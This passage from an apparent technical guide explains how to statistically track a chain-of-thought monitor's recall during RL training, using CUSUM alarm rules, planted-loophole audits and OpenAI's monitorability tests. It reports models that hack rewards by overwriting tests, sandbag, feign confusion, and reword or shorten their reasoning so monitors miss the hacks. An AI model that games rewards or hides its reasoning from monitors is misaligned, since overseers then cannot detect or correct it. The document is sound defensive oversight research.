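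*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) sets a numerical threshold for a related problem, in which models start to misbehave broadly after training on narrow data. Its method predicts each checkpoint's rate of misaligned answers and raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%. The researchers chose that threshold by fitting the predictor on two random seeds and testing it on a third, using a score that weights precision twice as heavily as recall. A 5% threshold scored very slightly better, but 6% had a lower miss rate. A team worried about hidden hacking might reverse the weighting, because a missed alarm would do more harm than a false one.

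Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated when hacking began in runs where they had planted a known bias in the judge. They smoothed two signals, the gap between the biased and unbiased rewards and the share of high-scoring outputs that used the shortcut, and took the first step at which both crossed their limits. They repeated this for 12 preset pairs of limits. In four of the six runs where hacking occurred, all the estimates fell within 14 steps of each other, but in another they ranged from step 301 to step 443. The timing of an alarm can therefore depend heavily on the limits, so a team should try several on pilot data before choosing. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training, which improved the final models.

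These rules all watch for misbehaviour itself, not for a monitor that has stopped detecting it. Factories and hospitals have long had the same statistical problem, a yes-or-no outcome whose rate may worsen at an unknown time. A standard tool for it is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. ISO's *Control charts* (2021) is an international standard for such charts and covers yes-or-no data. The example below adapts the method to a monitor's recall, using made-up numbers throughout.

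### Fixing the baseline

The baseline is the recall the team expects if the penalty doesn't lead the model to hide its reasoning. The team estimates it from checkpoints saved before the penalty starts and from a control run that continues without the penalty.

A team can't borrow an alarm threshold from another model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the monitor Haiku 4.5 read transcripts with the reasoning removed. On one set of coding tasks, it caught 86% of the hacks by gpt-oss-20b but only 61% of those by the character-trained models. The monitor's threshold for flagging a transcript also has to stay fixed. On these tasks, the study's 2% false-positive limit allowed only about four flags among 187 honest episodes. If a team reset the threshold at each checkpoint from a sample that small, recall would fluctuate with it.

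One control run isn't enough to set a threshold. In the coding task of *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gpt-oss-20b's monitorability score averaged 0.27 over three seeds, with a spread just as large, because in some seeds the chain of thought had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code". The control runs should also use the same number of attempts per problem as the penalised run, since *SimHack*, which draws on 325 training runs, found that hacking starts sooner with more attempts.

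Suppose the monitor catches 462 of 500 confirmed hacks from before the penalty, a recall of 92.4% with a 95% interval of about 90% to 95%. The team should use the lower end, 90%, as the baseline, because an overestimated baseline makes ordinary misses look like a fall in recall.

### The smallest fall worth catching

With enough data, a test will detect a fall of one percentage point, which rarely justifies a pause. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) fixes a tolerance in advance and treats any smaller change as benign. For monitor recall, the undetected hack rate u is a sensible basis for choosing the tolerance. If the model hacks on 20% of attempts, u is 2% at a recall of 90%, 4% at 80% and 6% at 70%. A team that could accept twice as many undetected hacks but not three times as many would set the alarm at a recall of 70%.

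How soon the alarm goes off also depends on which average the team compares with the tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the average risk over all time steps so far. In a training run, good early checkpoints would keep this average low after a late collapse. If u is 2% for 40 checkpoints and then jumps to 10%, the average doesn't exceed 5% until the 25th checkpoint after the jump.

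### Why a fresh test at every checkpoint fails

A team that tests at each of 50 checkpoints whether recall is below the baseline, and pauses at the first result significant at the usual 5% level, will probably pause even if recall hasn't fallen. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Results from neighbouring checkpoints aren't fully independent, which lowers the figure somewhat.

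Dividing the 5% by the number of tests fixes the false alarms but slows detection. Each of the 50 tests must use a level of 0.1%. With 20 confirmed hacks per checkpoint and a baseline recall of 90%, only eight or more misses would trigger an alarm. If recall had fallen to 70%, a checkpoint would reach eight misses only 23% of the time, so detection would take more than four checkpoints on average, or about 88 hacks. Five misses at one checkpoint and six at the next would not trigger an alarm, because each test uses only the results from its own checkpoint. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, raise a similar objection to judging surgeons on results pooled over a period. They show that a CUSUM chart, which is updated after each operation, performs better than a common alternative chart.

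Some tests stay valid however often the team checks the results. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that multiplies the evidence from each observation and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole run. For 5%, the limit is 20. A long period of good recall delays a later alarm. After 200 hacks at the baseline recall, the test would need about 170 more hacks to detect a fall to 70%, compared with about 20 if recall had been 70% from the start.

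### A CUSUM test on confirmed hacks

CUSUM removes that problem by never letting the evidence in favour of the baseline build up. For each confirmed hack, it asks how much likelier the monitor's verdict would be at the alarm recall than at the baseline recall. With a baseline of 90% and an alarm recall of 70%:

- a miss has probability 0.3 at the alarm recall and 0.1 at the baseline, a ratio of 3, whose natural logarithm is 1.10
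- a catch has probability 0.7 at the alarm recall and 0.9 at the baseline, a ratio of 0.78, whose natural logarithm is −0.25

The team keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero. Each miss adds 1.10, each catch subtracts 0.25, and S never goes below zero:

S after this hack = max(0, S before it + 1.10 for a miss or − 0.25 for a catch)

The alarm sounds when S reaches 7. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same formula for surgical outcomes. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), Page introduced the method for quality control, and Moustakides later proved that it minimises the worst-case delay for a given mean time to a false alarm. The proof assumes independent observations and known rates before and after the change.

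**False alarms.** While recall stays at 90%, the average likelihood ratio is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which equals 1, so a sum started at any given hack has at most an e⁻⁷ chance (about 1 in 1,097) of ever reaching 7. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows how to turn this chance into a minimum for the mean run to a false alarm, which here is about 1,100 confirmed hacks.

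**Delay.** If recall falls to 70%, S rises by an average of 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154, per hack. Dividing 7 by 0.154 gives roughly 46 hacks to detection. If recall falls to 20%, the average rise is 0.83, and detection takes 8 or 9 hacks. These figures are approximate because the sum usually passes 7 by a little, which adds to the delay, and the floor at zero shortens it.

The team has to check attempts until it has found that many hacks, so the cost depends on the hack rate h.

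| | Confirmed hacks | Attempts at h = 20% | Attempts at h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the mean run to a false alarm | 1,100 | 5,500 | 55,000 |
| Average detection, recall 70% | 46 | 230 | 2,300 |
| Average detection, recall 20% | 8–9 | about 42 | about 420 |

Confirmed hacks come from attempts that the team has fully checked, whether or not the monitor flagged them. If the team checks only 5% of training attempts, the model will have produced about 920 hacks by the time the team has confirmed 46.

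The test can miss small falls below the baseline. Misses and catches cancel out on average at a recall of about 81%, so S tends to return to zero when recall is higher than that. A team that needs to detect a fall to 80% should recompute the weights for it. A miss then adds 0.69 to S, a catch subtracts 0.12, and detection takes about 158 hacks. With weights computed for a fall to 50%, the test would detect a fall of that size in about 14 hacks.

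### Trading delay against false alarms

Raising the limit increases the detection delay linearly but reduces false alarms exponentially. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on the statistician Gary Lorden, describes his 1971 result that the limit can be set to the logarithm of the average number of observations the user wants between false alarms.

That rule is conservative because it uses the minimum. A closer approximation, which accounts for how far S overshoots the limit, gives a mean run before a false alarm that is about 14 times longer.

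| Limit | Minimum for the mean run to a false alarm | Closer estimate | Average detection, recall 70% | Average detection, recall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 hacks | 750 hacks | 26 hacks | 5 hacks |
| 5 | 148 | 2,100 | 33 | 6 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 16,000 | 46 | 8–9 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 120,000 | 59 | 11 |

*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. If the mean time is M confirmed hacks, the chance of a false alarm in a run with n confirmed hacks is therefore about 1 − e^(−n/M). With a limit of 7 and 1,000 confirmed hacks, the closer estimate of M gives a chance of about 6%. Using only the minimum for M, the chance could be as high as around 60%, which might lead a team to raise the limit unnecessarily. A team can easily check the estimate by simulating the test on made-up data with a recall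 of 90%.

The run's length matters because a CUSUM test with a fixed limit will eventually give a false alarm, as *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) points out. The paper proposes a limit that rises with the logarithm of time. For a run of planned length, it's simpler to choose one fixed limit based on the expected number of hacks.

The right limit also depends on how disruptive a needless pause would be, and pauses can be long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in 2026 a significant number of OpenAI's workloads stayed paused until the company had moved them to upgraded environments. However, every step of undetected hacking gives the model more practice at it.

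A team can weigh false alarms against delayed detection when considering whether to raise the limit by one. Suppose it expects 1,000 confirmed hacks in the run and thinks there is a 30% chance that recall will fall to 70%. Raising the limit from 7 to 8 lowers the chance of a false alarm from about 6% to about 2%. It also delays detection by 6.5 confirmed hacks if recall falls, or about 2 on average over all runs. The higher limit is worth it only if the team considers a needless pause worse than a delay of about 50 confirmed hacks. If audits confirm 20 hacks every 20 training steps, that delay would let hidden hacking continue for about another 50 steps.

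Using two limits makes the choice easier. A warning at 4 might only lead someone to recheck the labels behind the recent misses. A run with 1,000 confirmed hacks will probably produce at least one false warning, but rechecking a few labels takes little work.

### A separate limit on undetected hacks

Recall can fall without u rising, and u can rise while recall stays level, so each needs its own limit. The team should record which limit a run has crossed.

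The same method works for u, except that every fully checked attempt counts, not only the hacks. With a baseline u of 2% and an alarm level of 6%, an undetected hack adds 1.10, as before, and any other attempt subtracts about 0.042. With a limit of 7, detecting a rise to 6% takes about 260 attempts, and detecting a rise to 15% takes about 54.

The team should run the same tests on the control, because u can also rise without a penalty.

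A third threshold should detect when a model's responses collapse. Wong and colleagues treat a run as degenerate when its share of correct answers drops below half the original model's, and a team can use the same threshold.

### When recall is not measurable

If the penalty makes hacks rare, the recall test has too little data to trigger an alarm, even if recall has fallen. The team therefore needs to set a minimum number of confirmed hacks and report recall below that number as "not measurable" instead of normal.

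The alarm recall of 70% suggests a minimum number of confirmed hacks. A monitor whose recall had fallen to 70% would still catch eight hacks out of eight 5.8% of the time, and nine out of nine 4.0% of the time. The team therefore needs at least nine hacks to rule out such a fall at the 5% level, even if the monitor catches them all. If the monitor misses two, the team needs at least 19. A monitor with a baseline recall of 90% would miss two hacks in 20 on average, so 20 is a reasonable minimum. The team can reach it by combining recent checkpoints, but including checkpoints that are too old could hide a new fall in recall.

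The team should require at least 20 hacks only before it gives an all-clear. If the monitor misses seven confirmed hacks in a row, S rises from zero to above 7. At a recall of 90%, seven straight misses would happen once in ten million sequences of seven, so the team shouldn't ignore them just because it has fewer than 20 hacks.

At a hack rate of 2%, auditing 100 attempts per checkpoint turns up about two hacks, so collecting 20 hacks takes about ten checkpoints. Auditing more attempts or adding tasks with planted loopholes shortens the wait.

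### Correlated attempts

All the figures so far assume that hacks are independent. Repeated attempts at the same task break that assumption, which can severely affect a running sum.

In an extreme case, each hacked task supplies five hacks, and the monitor either catches all five or misses all five. A missed task then adds 5.5 to S. A second missed task among the next four triggers an alarm, which happens about a third of the time even if recall is still 90%. The mean number of hacks before a false alarm drops from around 16,000 to around 200.

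The simplest remedy is to use only one hack per task at each checkpoint, chosen at random before anyone sees which hacks the monitor flagged. The tasks should also vary between checkpoints, or the same few difficult ones will add to S every time. If the team needs to keep all its data, it can create thousands of artificial histories by resampling whole tasks from the baseline period, run the test on each, and raise the limit until false alarms are as rare as it wants.

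More general methods exist, but they take more statistical work than selecting one hack per task. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing for a change in the distribution of each new observation given the earlier ones, which allows for dependence between them. *E-detectors* (2022) offers tests that don't assume a particular distribution for the data.

### Pooling different kinds of hack

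Keeping a separate running sum for each kind of hack helps for the same reason as reporting recall by kind. Suppose 90% of hacks edit the tests and 10% recognise the tests' inputs and treat them specially. The monitor catches 92% of the first kind and 72% of the second, so overall recall is 90%. If the monitor then stops catching the second kind, overall recall drops only to 83%. That is still above the 81% at which misses and catches cancel out, so the overall sum S keeps falling back towards zero.

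A separate sum for the rarer kind of hack would detect the fall in recall. With a baseline of 72% and an alarm recall of 40%, each miss adds 0.76 to the sum, and ten misses in a row set off the alarm. That takes about 100 hacks of all kinds, since only one in ten is of the rarer kind. Extra sums cause more false alarms, but with five sums, adding 1.6 (the logarithm of 5) to each limit roughly compensates.

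Pooling can also produce a false alarm when the mix of tasks changes. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* reports that the mix of patients can strongly affect how often a hospital's chart gives false alarms. Risk-adjusted charts give each patient weights that reflect the risk of the operation, and a team can weight hacks by task type in the same way. If the monitor has always caught only half of the hacks on multi-file tasks, and the alarm recall there is 30%, a miss adds 0.34 instead of 1.10. A shift towards those tasks then doesn't look like a fall in recall.

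### Slow drift

CUSUM charts suit gradual change as well as sudden jumps. Auburn University's quality-control course notes, *INSY 7330-6*, describe gradual shifts as the charts' main use. But a slow decline goes unnoticed at first because of the blind spot just below the baseline. If recall falls by one percentage point for every 20 confirmed hacks, it takes about 170 hacks to drop from 90% to 81%, and S reaches 7 only about 140 hacks later, when recall is about 74%. A second sum, with weights for a fall to 80%, would respond sooner.

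Continually updating the baseline from recent checkpoints to account for drift can hide a large decline in recall. If each checkpoint is compared only with the few before it, recall can fall gradually from 90% to 30% without ever being far below its recent average. The baseline should stay fixed for the whole run, unless the team changes the monitor and rescores the old attempts.

### A baseline that is wrong or already obfuscated

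If the team freezes the baseline at 90% but the true starting recall is 85%, the average number of hacks before a false alarm drops from around 16,000 to around 700, and the chance of a false alarm within 1,000 hacks rises from 6% to about 76%. The baseline therefore needs hundreds of confirmed hacks, and it's safer to use the lower end of the interval. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives limits for a test that doesn't need a known starting rate.

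A test for change can't detect obfuscation that predates its first measurement, and earlier training may have put pressure on the chain of thought without anyone noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes similar accidents in several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A team that starts from such a model may measure its baseline on reasoning that has already changed.

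Recall can also be low from the start, without any pressure from a monitor, which makes a further fall much harder to detect. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the monitor flagged only 18% of hacking attempts on average. A CUSUM test weighted for the fall in question needs about 11 hacks to detect a drop in recall from 90% to 45%, but about 216 to detect a drop from 18% to 9%.

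Baseline recall therefore has to meet a fixed minimum before the penalty starts. If recall is below, say, 80%, the monitor already misses more than a fifth of the hacks, and an alarm for further decline would give false reassurance. Measuring recall on the oldest available checkpoint of the same model, ideally from before any reinforcement learning, can show whether recall has already dropped, if that checkpoint hacks often enough. The limit on u should likewise depend on how much undetected hacking the team can accept, not only on how much there was at the start.

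### A filled-in alarm rule

A complete rule for one planted loophole, a test file that the model can overwrite, might look like this. The run lasts 1,000 steps, and the model starts with a hack rate of about 20% on tasks with this loophole.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Audit | every 20 steps, one attempt at each of 100 tasks drawn at random from a larger pool |
| Confirmed hack | a program finds that the attempt overwrote the tests and received the reward |
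| Baseline recall | 90%, the lower end of the interval from 500 hacks before the penalty |
| Condition for starting | baseline recall of at least 80% |
| Test on r | miss +1.10, catch −0.25, floor at zero |
| Limits on r | warning at 4, alarm at 7 |
| Test on u | undetected hack +1.10, any other attempt −0.042, floor at zero, alarm at 7 |
| Honest solutions | alarm if they fall below half the starting rate |
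| Not measurable | fewer than 20 confirmed hacks in the last two audits combined |
| Control | three seeds without the penalty, with the same audits and tests |
| Fixed until the end | monitor version, prompt and threshold, baseline, weights and limits |

The team updates each sum once per audit, using that audit's totals. Compared with updating after each hack, this can delay an alarm slightly but can't cause an extra one. The first six audits after the penalty starts might go as follows.

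| Audit | Confirmed hacks | Caught | Missed | Recall | Sum for r | u | Sum for u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 89% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 73% | 1.65 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 71% | 3.55 | 4% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 5.95 | 4% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 58% | 9.70 | 5% | 2.6 |

The warning comes at audit 5 and the alarm at audit 6, after 53 hacks at the lower recall. None of the six audits would have triggered an alarm alone at the 0.1% level, since even five misses in 12 hacks would have a 0.4% chance if recall were 90%. The hack rate has dropped from 20% to 12%, so a chart of hacking alone would look encouraging. The sum for u is still well below its limit, although u has more than doubled. The team should therefore record audit 6 as "alarm on r, no alarm on u".

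## Applying the test to production training

The alarm rule above needs a program that confirms every hack. In production training, where a company prepares a model for release, most tasks have no planted loophole and no such program. For those tasks, the team knows the flag rate q but not the hack rate h or the monitor's recall r.

A random audit of unflagged attempts still works, but human review of long production tasks is expensive. A cheaper check uses a second monitor that is given the model's actions but not its chain of thought. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers confirm 120 hacks among the attempts this action monitor flags, and that the chain-of-thought monitor also flagged 90 of them. If those 120 are typical of all the hacks, the chain-of-thought monitor's recall is about 75%. If it has flagged 300 confirmed hacks in total, the attempts being audited contain about 300/0.75,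 or 400, hacks. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The hacks that reviewers find may well not be typical. A hack that is obvious in the code is probably obvious in the reasoning too, in which case the recall estimate of 75% is too high and the estimated total of 400 hacks is too low. The trend in recall is more reliable than its level. If the monitor used to catch 90 of every 120 hacks that reviewers found and now catches only 30, while reviewers keep seeing the same kinds of hack, the reasoning has become less informative about those hacks.

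The team can also question the model afterwards. OpenAI tried this on four of its reasoning models, with questions such as whether the model had done something sketchy. The model could still see the original prompt, its reasoning and its answer. A monitor that read the new chain of thought generally did better, especially where the model had originally reasoned with little effort. Reading only the model's reply helped less. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. During training, the team would have to keep the follow-up exchange from affecting the reward, or the replies would come under the same pressure as the original reasoning.

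The remaining option is to give every checkpoint a standard set of tests with known answers and use the score to estimate the monitor's recall on production tasks.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

The most developed set comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*. It contains 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them, of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's environment, for instance by adding a hint to the prompt. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
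- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- Outcome-property tests check something measurable about the output, such as whether the model hacked a coding task. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or actions.

In its simple form, the g-mean² score is recall times specificity, or r(1 − f). Unlike accuracy, it doesn't fall merely because hacking becomes more common. Process tests measure only recall. A wrong answer doesn't show which steps the model attempted, so these tests have no usable negatives to measure specificity with.

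Intervention tests need a more complicated version because comparing answers with and without a hint gives the minimum share that the hint caused, but doesn't identify which ones. If that share is 60%, the monitor gets full recall by reporting the hint's influence in any 60% of the hinted answers. This makes full recall far too easy when the hint is weak. If the hint raises the rate of the hinted answer only from 30% to 31%, a monitor gets full recall by flagging one in 31 of those answers.

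Weak effects can also be pure noise. With 30 responses per condition, a hint that does nothing will seem to raise the rate of the target answer on up to half of the problems. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) therefore splits the responses, using 18 per condition (60%) to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 12 to calculate the score. To qualify, the apparent effect must exceed 1.96 times its standard error. If 4 of the 18 responses without the hint contain the target answer, at least 10 of the 18 with it must do so. Without the split, the luck that helped some problems qualify would also affect the score.

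OpenAI made this change after a false alarm. In one of its large reinforcement learning runs, the monitor's score on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to drop late in training. But the effect of the instruction to sandbag had also dropped towards zero. When the researchers read samples, they found that many of the wrong answers were not the ones the prompt had suggested. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the monitor's score was falling because ordinary mistakes were counted as sandbagging it had missed. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the problems qualify from about step 600 onwards, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps.

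A team that tracks this score during training should therefore plot the share of qualifying problems beside it. The reporting limits are also lenient. Tests without an intervention need only three positive cases, and recall measured on three hacks can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* requires interventions to have an effect in at least 5% of cases, which differs from OpenAI's minimum, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

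Researchers ran the released hint tests on three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 16% to 24% of the problems in two of the datasets qualified, but only 3% to 5% in the third. Different problems qualify for different models, so two models' scores on the same test may cover different problems. This can also happen between two checkpoints of one model, and a team can check for it by recalculating the scores on only the problems that qualified at both.

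They also found that some "impossible" coding tasks were possible. These tasks require a program far shorter or faster than a reference solution, and the scoring counts any program that passes as a cheat. In one task, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93. When the researchers stopped counting honest solutions and hacks with a reasonable justification as cheating, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points on both versions of the length test. The two versions had only 24 and 10 passing attempts, but an increase makes sense because labelling honest attempts as hacks lowers measured recall.

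Of the three types, only the outcome-property tests directly measure whether a monitor catches misbehaviour. A model that readily mentions a hint on a science question may still overwrite a test without mentioning it. An average over all three types can therefore hide the result that matters for tracking reward hacks.

OpenAI reported mostly reassuring results in December 2025. Monitorability rose early in two of its large training runs and then changed little, and most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. One exception was Scruples, a test of sycophantic reasoning, where scores were very low. Other developers have started to use the metric too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, and finds that they match on the process tasks.

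OpenAI's two posts about the tests don't report how the score behaves on a model known to have learned obfuscation. A team can check this by training a small model under a monitor penalty until planted-loophole tasks show that recall has collapsed, then running the standard tests on checkpoints from before and after. If the score barely changes, the tests don't measure what that penalty damaged, and a steady score in the production run would be poor evidence that recall hasn't fallen.

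### What a combined score can hide

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a real example of a misleading g-mean². On the impossible coding tasks, it scored slightly higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when both wrote long chains of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this to Sol's reasoning on attempts that counted as honest, which included test-set tuning, timing tricks, and hacks that Sol tried and then reverted. The monitor flagged some of those attempts, which lowered its specificity on Sol and therefore Sol's score. Astra's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its reasoning gave its hacks away more often.

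The first two rows of this table show how the case might look, using made-up numbers. The last column assumes the model hacks on 20% of attempts.

| | Recall | Specificity | g-mean² | Undetected hack rate u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 80% | 64% | 4.0% |
| Newer model, fewer false alarms | 80% | 90% | 72% | 4.0% |
| Newer model, fewer false alarms and lower recall | 72% | 95% | 68% | 5.6% |

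In the second row, the score rises by eight points, although the monitor catches no more hacks than before. In the third row, the score is still above its starting value, even though undetected hacks have increased by 40%.

A monitor penalty could easily produce the third row. It applies to any suspicious text, including a model's passing remarks about shortcuts before it solves a task honestly. As those remarks disappear, false alarms become rarer and specificity rises. If written plans for real hacks disappear at the same time, the gain in specificity hides part of the loss in recall.

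Plotting recall and specificity separately solves this. It also avoids confusing their product with their geometric mean, which is the square root of the product. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a comparison of 12 models, reports the geometric mean for its outcome-property tests. The second row's 72% would be 85% as a geometric mean.

### Whether planted tasks represent the rest

A team that measures recall on planted-loophole tasks also needs to know whether the result applies to its other tasks. In a small experiment on two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, obfuscation spread to tasks the models had not been trained on.

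The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The system prompt told the model to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured answers that used it. An overseer, also a language model, lowered the reward if the text it read revealed the hack. In some runs the overseer read the chain of thought, and in others it read only the summary that the trained model wrote afterwards. Each run trained the model on three of the sets and 800 ordinary questions. The researchers then tested it on the remaining set and on medical questions in which the user stated a dangerous false belief.

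On the unseen questions, the models kept exploiting the leak, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. This happened when the penalty applied to the chain of thought and, as with the output-only penalties described earlier, when it applied only to the summary. Sometimes the model pretended to be confused and "guessed" the rewarded answer. At other times it wrote sentences barely related to the question, or reasoned normally without mentioning the leak. A monitor that learned to recognise one of these styles could miss the others.

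The experiment doesn't show how often such transfer happens. The researchers ran four seeds and show graphs of the clearest examples of unwanted transfer. When they removed the tags that marked the leaked information during training, the larger model still obfuscated on two of the four left-out sets, but not clearly on the other two. The tasks were also easy to hack without written reasoning. A hack that requires several planned steps may stay visible for longer.

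A penalty on ordinary tasks may transfer to planted-loophole tasks that never enter training and reduce monitor recall there too. A production team can therefore treat a drop in recall on the planted tasks as a warning that the penalty has damaged monitoring on the ordinary ones. This works only if the team keeps the planted tasks out of the reward, because once the model trains on them, their recall also reflects that training.

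A normal result on planted tasks is less informative than a bad one, because the model may have learned to obfuscate its reasoning on other tasks but not on these. The team therefore needs to plant many kinds of loophole, not just collect many attempts. Suppose it plants four kinds and measures monitor recall of 85%, 80%, 45% and 82%, each from hundreds of hacks. The average is 73%. But if the four are a random sample of the kinds the model might exploit, a rough 95% prediction interval for the next kind runs from about 6% to 100%. More attempts at the same four would not narrow it. With twelve kinds and the same average and spread, the interval would still run from 30% to 100%.

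Real loopholes are not a random sample of the ones designers think to plant, so even that interval is optimistic. The best remedy is to turn each new hack that reviewers find in production into a planted task. The planted set will then gradually come to resemble the model's actual hacks, although it will always lag behind them.

### Accidental grading of chains of thought

A production run may put pressure on the chain of thought without anyone intending it. In 2026 OpenAI built an automated system to look for this in its past training, and found that graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) had seen chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for released models. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

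Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a draft of the company's report and mostly agreed with its finding of no clear loss of monitorability. The review also explains what each test could have missed.

| What OpenAI checked | Result | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Whether seeing the chain of thought changed the grader's scores | Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts | The chain of thought changed a small share of scores, perhaps 1% |
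| The monitorability score during the affected stages | Fairly constant | The model stopped making rare but important statements |
| A repeat of training for GPT-5.4 Instant | No effect on the monitorability score | GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI did not retrain, behaved differently |
| Separate experiments with pressure on the chain of thought | Various properties of the text did not change substantially | Other properties respond faster |

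The last line of evidence is stronger than it may look, because all but one of those experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident did in any released model. Redwood worries that the experiments measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, while the dangerous change might be the loss of occasional remarks about misaligned goals.

The amount of exposure is hard to judge from percentages, because a tiny share of a frontier training run can still be a lot of text. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In Redwood's hypothetical case described earlier, where 0.1% of the affected attempts mention power-seeking, the pressure reaches 15 attempts per million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model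 reads and writes. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's scores, about 1.5 billion tokens would have been subject to some pressure. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

Redwood estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident raised about deploying the models. It sees perhaps a 3% chance that the accident taught the models to suppress such remarks. Both numbers are judgements, and Redwood adds that the report would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

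A team can calculate how large a fall in recall its own null result rules out. Suppose it measures recall on 200 hacks before the accident and 200 after, and gets 90% both times. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, which excludes a fall to 80% but not to 85%. A finding of "no significant change" is therefore useful only with the interval, which the team should compare with the smallest fall it decided in advance to care about.

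Detecting rare statements requires much larger samples. If a model mentions a certain goal in one chain of thought per thousand, a reader has to search about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mention. To show that such statements have disappeared, the team must find them in earlier checkpoints and then search thousands of samples from later ones. It can do this only if it kept the full text of the chains of thought.

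Anthropic has disclosed comparable errors, of which Redwood Research counts three. One is the 8% exposure in Claude Mythos described earlier. An earlier error affected only Opus 4.6, in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood attributes the third, in Opus 4, to a miscommunication. The 8% exposure is larger than OpenAI's 1.5%, but it didn't necessarily do more harm, because text that a grader can see can have little effect on its scores.

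These accidents do not show that a deliberate monitor penalty is safe. The graders were not checking the reasoning for misbehaviour, and the reasoning could have influenced OpenAI's graders only slightly. A monitor penalty makes the reward depend directly on whether the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, so its effect per attempt is much larger.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring than its results from December 2025. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the new findings as largely based on adversarial evaluations, in which researchers instruct the model to evade monitoring, and Astra succeeded in some of them. But Astra also scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard tests, which include no such instruction.

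OpenAI ran those tests with three versions of the monitor. One read only the chain of thought, one read only actions and outputs, and one read everything.

| What the monitor read | Astra's average score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap at longer lengths |
| Actions and outputs only | higher |
| Everything | lower at most lengths |

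Most of the gap in the first row arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter. They often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed, and were more often empty. On several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. That comparison tests whether Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's at the same length, but it doesn't measure how much a monitor misses in practice, because users choose a reasoning setting rather than a length. When both models used the medium setting, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

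On the impossible coding tasks, the test closest to reward hacking, Astra scored worse even among short chains of thought of similar length. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's threshold between suspicious and acceptable, and partly to Astra's wording. Sol tended to say that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary modularisation (splitting code into parts). OpenAI finds this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but doesn't consider it proof of deliberate obfuscation.

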